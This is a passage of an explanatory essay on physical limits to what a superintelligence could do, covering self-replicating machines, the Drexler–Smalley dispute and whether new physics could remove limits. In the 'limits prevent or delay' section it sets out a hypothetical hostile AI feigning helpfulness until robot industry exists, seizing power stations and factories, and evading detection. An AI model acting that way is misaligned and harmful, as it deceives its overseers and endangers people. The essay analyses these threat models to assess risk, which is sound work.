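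The doubling time matters less than whether it keeps falling. Suppose an automated industry starts with 100,000 robots and grows a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. At a constant year per doubling, this takes 30 years. If experience halves the doubling time after every three doublings, it takes only

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512) ≈ 6 years

By then, each doubling would take less than a day. No current type of factory could double nearly that fast, but some living things can. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, fruit flies in days, and algae in less than a day.

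### The dispute over molecular machines

The long dispute about molecular manufacturing concerns whether artificial machines could grow that fast and build much more than cells can. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992) that tiny mechanical arms could build objects by pressing reactive molecules into exactly the right places. One of his published designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler calculated that factories of this kind could double every hour.

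An obvious objection is that heat would shake such small arms too much. For an arm of stiffness *K*, the typical thermal displacement of the tip is √(*kT*/*K*). With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this is

√(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ / 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres

or about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Thermal motion would therefore almost never move the tip to the wrong atom. This covers position only, and it doesn't show that the right chemical reaction would follow.

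Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected mainly on chemical grounds. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a reaction depends on all the atoms near the site, so an assembler would need to control many of them at once, and there isn't room for the "fat fingers" needed to hold them. The fingers would also be "sticky", because the atom being moved would bond to them and might not come off. He added that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to assemble 6 × 10²³ atoms, the number in 12 grams of carbon. Machines that copied themselves could avoid this delay. Starting with one, if each made a copy every second, there would be about 10¹⁸ of them after a minute.

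Drexler replied in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in cells, guide reactions without gripping individual atoms. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme might work but said that enzymes need water, which would rule out making steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together instead of solvents and thermal motion. Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to a mechanical world and left real chemistry behind.

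Smalley's objections count against some designs more than others. Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. So a tool's "fingers" aren't always too fat or too sticky to place an atom. But these experiments handled one atom at a time, slowly and at low temperatures, and nobody has built anything like Drexler's factories in the 34 years since *Nanosystems*.

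The US National Academies reviewed Drexler's proposal in 2006 at the request of Congress. Their committee neither endorsed nor dismissed it. The committee found that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory but couldn't reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies they would eventually reach. It recommended funding research that produces experimental demonstrations. This assessment still seems fair.

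Living cells settle part of the dispute, because they show that microscopic machines can copy themselves. An alga is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre across that builds copies of itself from water, carbon dioxide and some minerals. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that proteins help build materials that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. Cells don't prove that self-copying machines could be made of diamond-like materials, or that one machine could build almost anything.

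There are reasons to expect some improvement on biology. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and evolution can reach a new design only through a series of small steps that each work. Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell shows how large the improvement might be. The cell would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres in a diamond or corundum shell and, in theory, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that his exact design may well not work.

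They also cite a calculation by Freitas that replicators living on sunlight and air could darken the sky in less than three days. The energy supply doesn't rule this out. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram, and a diamond film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. Sunlight at the ground averages about 180 watts per square metre, so machines that used a tenth of it could make the film in

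0.0035 × 33,000,000 / 18 ≈ 6,400 seconds

or less than two hours. The uncertain part is whether anybody, or any system, could design and build the first replicator.

### Which limits prevent harm and which delay it

None of these limits makes every catastrophe impossible. Some permanently rule out particular methods, while others add a delay that may not be long enough to matter.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it only delays |
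|---|---|---|
| Information needed for control | Precise control of anything the agent can't observe | Control that becomes possible with more sensors |
| Signal delay | Steering fast, unstable things from far away | Very little, once a controller is on the spot |
| Experiment time | Instant discovery where theory and data fall short | New medicines, materials and weapons |
| Building time | Overnight growth with ordinary factories | Replacing the industry that people run |
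| Chemistry of small machines | Perhaps some of Drexler's designs | Any designs that chemistry permits |

The information bound offers less protection than it seems to, because destruction usually needs much less information than control. Suppose a machine has ten dials with ten positions each and works at only one combination. Setting it correctly takes log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33 bits of information, but breaking it takes none, because almost any turn of a dial will stop it from working. Similarly, a virus that starts a pandemic copies itself, so whoever releases it doesn't need to steer it from person to person.

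Amodei's factors also limit a hostile system less than a helpful one. He notes that an AI with bad aims might ignore the human constraints. A new medicine typically spends years in trials to show that it is safe as well as effective, but a weapon doesn't have to be safe. A hostile system could also take over existing power stations and factories through their computers instead of waiting for its own industry to double.

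On the other side, a hostile plan may have to work without a rehearsal. If a plan has 20 new steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Testing the steps in advance would improve those odds, but real tests take time, use materials and may alert somebody. Simulations help only as far as they match reality, and few plans can do without real tests entirely. Good planners also include alternatives for steps that fail, so 12% is too low for a flexible plan.

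A delay protects people only if they notice something during it and can still act. If defenders have a 5% chance each month of discovering a hostile project, a one-month project has a 5% chance of discovery, and a two-year project has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

If the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the two-year figure falls to 11%. Freitas made a physical version of the optimistic argument in 2000. Replicators that consumed living matter would give off heat, and he calculated that they would have to spread their work over about 20 months to keep the warming near 4 °C, close to the level he thought climate monitoring would immediately detect. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to find. He concluded that careful monitoring could give early warning in every scenario he examined. However, detection is useful only if the defenders have a way to stop the replicators.

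Yudkowsky and Soares say their case for extinction doesn't depend on molecular manufacturing, and the takeover in their book doesn't assume it. That makes the slower route more important. A system that killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories before it could replace them would soon stop working, so it would need people until it had built its own industry. During those years people could still shut it down, but they might not know they should, because the growth of that industry would look much like an economic boom. Governments and companies would have good reasons to build the robots themselves, and the system would have good reasons to be helpful until they were finished.

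## Whether new physics could remove the limits

Every physical limit depends on a theory, and a theory can pass its tests for centuries and still be wrong. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and Einstein replaced it in 1915. Even someone who accepts that old mistakes about aeroplanes and rockets prove little can argue that the laws behind today's limits may fail as Newton's did, and that a superintelligence would be well placed to find out where.

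### Discarded theories

Philosophers of science have made a general version of this argument. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the view that successful theories in a mature science are at least approximately true. He listed twelve theories that had worked well but described things that, as far as we can now tell, don't exist. These things include the crystal spheres that carried the planets, the fluid called caloric that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and the aether, a medium for light waves.

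The aether is his strongest example. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in the aether. A critic showed that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow. This sounded absurd, but the spot appeared in an experiment. James Clerk Maxwell later considered the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but relativity then made it unnecessary.

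Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen like these. He didn't count them, so the selection effects that distort lists of famous mistakes may distort his ratio too. If his ratio is right, a successful theory has about one chance in seven of describing real things. Laudan drew no conclusion about technology, but the open-ceiling view adds one step to his argument by inferring that if present theories are probably false, the limits derived from them are doubtful.

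The philosopher Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that such a ratio doesn't show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose every true theory succeeds and only 5% of false ones do. If early scientists proposed 1,000 theories and 8 were true, then 8 true theories and about 50 false ones succeeded, which is roughly Laudan's ratio. Now suppose half the theories scientists propose today are true. Out of 1,000 theories, all 500 true ones and 25 of the false ones succeed, so about 95% of the successful theories are true. Success is an equally good test in both periods, but the base rate, which is the share of true theories among all those proposed, is different.

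However, nobody knows today's base rate. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, point out that this undermines both sides. The usual argument for trusting science is that its success would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true, and that argument also needs a base rate. They think this is why the general debate makes no progress, and they see more promise in arguments about particular theories.

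Defenders of the miracle argument have given two replies. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that scientists don't pick theories at random. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that the miracle argument was only ever about well-established theories. Both replies also depend on the evidence for particular theories. A limit that follows from relativity is as well supported as relativity itself, even though older theories, such as the crystal spheres, were abandoned.

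### What survives when a theory falls

A limit can still hold even if the theory behind it described things that don't exist. Carnot believed in caloric, but his limit on heat engines still holds. Physicists have dropped the aether but still use the wave mathematics that predicts Fresnel's bright spot. According to Vickers (2013), one of the main replies to Laudan is that the parts of a false theory that produced its successes were approximately true. But it is hard to tell in advance which parts those are.

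A student once wrote to the science writer Isaac Asimov that scientists in every century think they understand the universe and are always wrong. Asimov (1988) replied in *The Relativity of Wrong* that some theories are much less wrong than others. He gave the example of the Earth's shape. A flat Earth would curve by 0 inches per mile, while a sphere of the Earth's size curves by about 8. Allowing for the bulge at the equator changes this to between 7.973 and 8.027 inches, and a satellite launched in 1958 led to a further correction of millionths of an inch. Each correction was smaller than the last, and nobody expects a later measurement to show that the Earth isn't roughly spherical.

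Relativity's corrections to Newton are just as small at ordinary speeds. In Newton's physics, a moving clock keeps the same time as one at rest. In Einstein's, a clock moving at speed *v* runs slow by a fraction of about *v*²/2*c*², as long as *v* is far below the speed of light *c*. For a car travelling at 30 metres a second, this is

30² / (2 × (3 × 10⁸)²) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

so the car would have to keep going for about six million years before its clock was one second behind. For astronauts returning from the Moon at 11 kilometres a second, the correction is still less than one part in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, where that approximation no longer works, the clock runs at less than half its normal rate.

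In response to this kind of argument, Laudan accepted that some of Newton's laws survive as approximations, but pointed out that old physics also had laws about the aether, which a theory without an aether can't preserve even approximately. This is a good objection to the philosophical view he was attacking, but it hardly affects physical limits, which concern measurable things such as speed, heat and work.

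His examples of general principles that failed are more worrying. Nineteenth-century chemists held that matter is never created or destroyed. But burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 33 million joules, and the products are lighter by that energy divided by *c*², which is less than half a millionth of a gram and was too little for those chemists to weigh. A uranium nucleus, however, loses about a thousandth of its mass when it splits. Asimov makes a similar point about relativity: without its tiny correction, the stars wouldn't shine. The old theory remains a good approximation only in the conditions where people have tested it, and a correction that is negligible there can be large elsewhere.

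Another revolution in physics wouldn't necessarily help a superintelligence, since new theories can tighten limits, as relativity did. After ten years of accelerating at one *g*, enough to give its crew their normal weight, a rocket would be travelling at ten times the speed of light according to Newton, but at 99.5% of it according to Einstein. Quantum mechanics likewise added a limit that classical physics lacked, the Margolus–Levitin bound on how fast a system with a given amount of energy can compute.

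### Why ordinary energies leave little room

Newton could not have known where his theory would fail. It fails for strong gravity, but for all he knew, it could equally have failed for very weak gravity or for spinning objects. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that we are better placed today, because modern theories come with a statement of the range in which they should work.

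Current physical theories are effective theories, which means they are accurate within a known range of energies and distances whatever deeper theory underlies them. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) notes that Newton could explain the planets' orbits without knowing what was inside the planets. Similarly, physicists can predict what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at very high ones.

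The theory Carroll has in mind is called the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every known force except gravity, with general relativity for gravity that isn't too strong. Physicists lack a complete quantum theory of gravity, but they do have one that works at ordinary energies, a point that *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) emphasises. Carroll's argument runs as follows:

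1. At everyday energies, nature follows some effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment in that range.
3. It could be incomplete in two ways. The known particles and forces might behave differently from what it predicts, or there might be unknown ones.
4. Any unexpected behaviour of the known ones would be too slight to matter.
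5. Any unknown particle or force must be too heavy, too weak or too rare to matter.
6. So we have good reason to think that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

The fourth step depends on energy. Physicists measure the energy of particles in electronvolts, one of which is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and accelerators have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹. Effects of a deeper theory should shrink at least in proportion to the energy, so in a reaction at 10 electronvolts they should be no larger than about

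10 / 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in ten billion. This assumes that the unknown numbers in the equations are neither very large nor very small. Such assumptions can mislead, since the mass of the Higgs particle is much lower than similar reasoning would suggest, a problem that *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) mentions. Carroll doesn't rely on the assumption alone, because experiments also limit these effects directly.

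His fifth step uses crossing symmetry, which implies that if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then smashing an electron into its antiparticle must sometimes create that particle, at a related rate. A particle that acted strongly on ordinary matter would therefore turn up in colliders. Even an invisible one would give other particles an additional way to decay, so they would decay faster. At CERN, physicists measured how fast the Z boson decays and inferred that 2.984 kinds of neutrino exist, with a margin of error of 0.008. Three kinds are known, and a fourth would have moved the result by about 120 times the margin of error. This rules out any unknown particle lighter than half a Z boson that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that only about one of those that pass through a person in a lifetime hits an atom.

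Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but if these particles fill space, they can't outweigh the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Near the Sun, dark matter amounts to about 3 × 10¹¹ electronvolts per litre, so the Earth's volume would contain at most about half a kilogram of these particles.

A new force might escape notice if it were too weak to detect between single particles but added up over large objects, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for one by measuring the pull between pieces of different materials. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any such force must be weaker than gravity, which pulls two people a metre apart together with a force about equal to the weight of a grain of sand. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but ordinary electric forces would still be much stronger.

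### The gaps in Carroll's argument

Carroll doesn't claim that his argument is a proof. Its first step assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, which roughly means that widely separated events don't affect each other. Given these assumptions, physicists expect any deeper theory to look like a quantum field theory at low energies, but nobody has proved this rigorously. Carroll also lists ways the argument could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that it appeared in a brain but not in a melon made of the same particles. Quantum events that look random might follow a hidden pattern. Or the world might not be entirely physical.

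The argument assumes relativity, so it can't count as evidence that nothing travels faster than light. That evidence has to come from direct tests. In 2017, for example, scientists detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, and gamma rays, which are a form of light, from a collision of two neutron stars. The two signals reached the Earth within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years, so their speeds can hardly have differed by more than one part in 10¹⁵.

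The Core Theory also leaves a lot unexplained. *Fingerprinting New Physics with Effective Field Theories* (2025) lists gravity, which the Standard Model omits, along with dark matter, dark energy and the universe's large excess of matter over antimatter. Physicists are practically certain that the Standard Model fails at high enough energies. Carroll also expects new particles and forces, but thinks they will be useless for technology because they will either take an enormous accelerator to produce and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to handle.

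Reaching the most extreme energies would be hard. Quantum gravity should become important at about 10²⁸ electronvolts per particle, while the Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons to about 7 × 10¹² electronvolts. The collider is 27 kilometres around, and a ring that reached 10²⁸ electronvolts with the same magnets would be more than 4,000 light years around. This is a conditional limit, because a better accelerator might be much smaller, but it shows how far present technology is from the conditions where physicists most expect to find new physics.

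A more serious gap in Carroll's argument is that physics with no role in everyday life could still be useful to a superintelligence. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole and perhaps 10¹⁶ times as heavy as a proton. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a particle could make protons decay without being used up. If they are right, an agent with a supply of monopoles could turn ordinary matter almost entirely into energy, releasing about a thousand times as much per kilogram as fission. Nobody has found a monopole, and no accelerator could make one this heavy. Even finding one would leave conservation of energy and the speed of light limit in place.

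### New laws and new uses of known laws

A surprising technology doesn't necessarily require new physical laws, though people often call it "new physics". According to Carroll, the pion, a particle discovered in 1947, is arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology. Every new technology since then, including quantum computers, has used already known particles and forces in new ways.

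Fission is the most dramatic example of a surprise from mostly known laws. When a uranium nucleus splits into two equal parts, each contains 46 protons, and their electric charges push them apart. Two protons one metre apart have a repulsion energy of 1.44 × 10⁻⁹ electronvolts, and the energy grows in proportion as the distance shrinks. For two fragments 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres apart, it is

46 × 46 × 1.44 × 10⁻⁹ / (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁸ electronvolts

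which is tens of millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction. The law of electric repulsion dates from 1785. The surprise in 1938 was that a neutron could split the nucleus at all. The example isn't perfectly clean, since physicists had discovered the neutron only in 1932 and were still working out what holds nuclei together. But fission overturned no established law.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that a nuclear bomb would seem obviously impossible to anyone who had never heard of one. Two inert lumps, each light enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when brought together in the right way. He suspects that nature holds other such possibilities, including cheap, simple ways to cause a catastrophe, and that a superintelligence would find them sooner. He admits this is largely an intuition, but nothing in Carroll's argument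 counts against it.

Superconductivity is a clearer example. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden cooled mercury to about 4 kelvin, and its electrical resistance vanished. Nobody had predicted this. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer used quantum mechanics, by then thirty years old, to explain that vibrations in the metal make its electrons pair up. Calculations based on such vibrations led many physicists to expect that no material would superconduct above 30 or 40 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that began to superconduct at about 35 kelvin, and within a year other researchers had one that superconducted at 93. Physicists still disagree about why, but hardly any of them suspect a new force, because the ceramic consists of ordinary electrons and nuclei.

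Surprises usually come from new uses of known laws because there are so many more of them to find. The 93-kelvin ceramic contains four elements: yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. About 80 elements are stable, and the number of ways to choose four of them is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1.6 million

before anyone decides on proportions, temperatures or pressures. Knowing the laws doesn't reveal which combinations are interesting, because exact calculations for many electrons grow exponentially. A superintelligence could search this space far faster than people can, and it wouldn't need to find a mistake in physics. It would overturn engineering limits and conditional ones, like the expected maximum for superconductors, and leave the physical limits alone.

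### Which limits would be last to fall

A limit is more secure if it depends on a principle that holds for many kinds of matter and force and has already survived a change of theory. Asimov notes that the laws of thermodynamics and the conservation of energy survived when quantum theory replaced the physics they came from. The second law is so robust because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, whatever the parts are made of. For example, the chance of finding 100 gas molecules all in the left half of a box is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

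Energy conservation has an equally general basis. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved in any theory of the usual mathematical form whose laws don't change with time. The known exception is the expanding universe, where light loses energy as its waves stretch and general relativity doesn't require a matching gain elsewhere. The effect is noticeable only over distances between galaxies, and nobody knows how to use it to power a machine.

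The speed-of-light limit is nearly as secure. If relativity is right, a signal that travels faster than light for one observer arrives before it was sent for another, and a chain of such signals could reach the sender's own past. So faster-than-light messages are possible only if relativity is wrong or effects can come before their causes.

General principles can still fail where nobody has checked them. Until 1956, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature work the same way in a mirror, another of the principles Laudan mentions. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested this for the weak nuclear force, and Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment soon showed that the weak force violates it. Energy conservation has passed its tests for that force too, including when energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, a problem that led to the discovery of the neutrino.

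The table ranks the main limits from most to least secure. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably change places.

| Limit | What it depends on | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's capacity; no program decides whether every program halts | Mathematical proof | Only a channel or machine that the proof doesn't describe |
| No perpetual motion; Carnot's limit; Landauer's limit on erasing | Conservation of energy; the counting of states | Laws that change with time, or that merge different states into one |
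| No signal faster than light | The structure of space and time | A failure of relativity |
| Margolus–Levitin bound on complete changes of state | Quantum mechanics | A failure of quantum mechanics |
| Bekenstein bound, where gravity is strong | Quantum theory and gravity together | A theory of quantum gravity that differs from what physicists expect |
| Two-week limit on daily weather forecasts | Models of the atmosphere | Better models, with no new physics |
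| No fast method for every problem in NP | An unproved conjecture | A mathematical discovery |

If new physics removed one limit, most of the others would still hold. An agent that could signal faster than light would still release heat whenever it erased a bit, and it would still need a source of energy.
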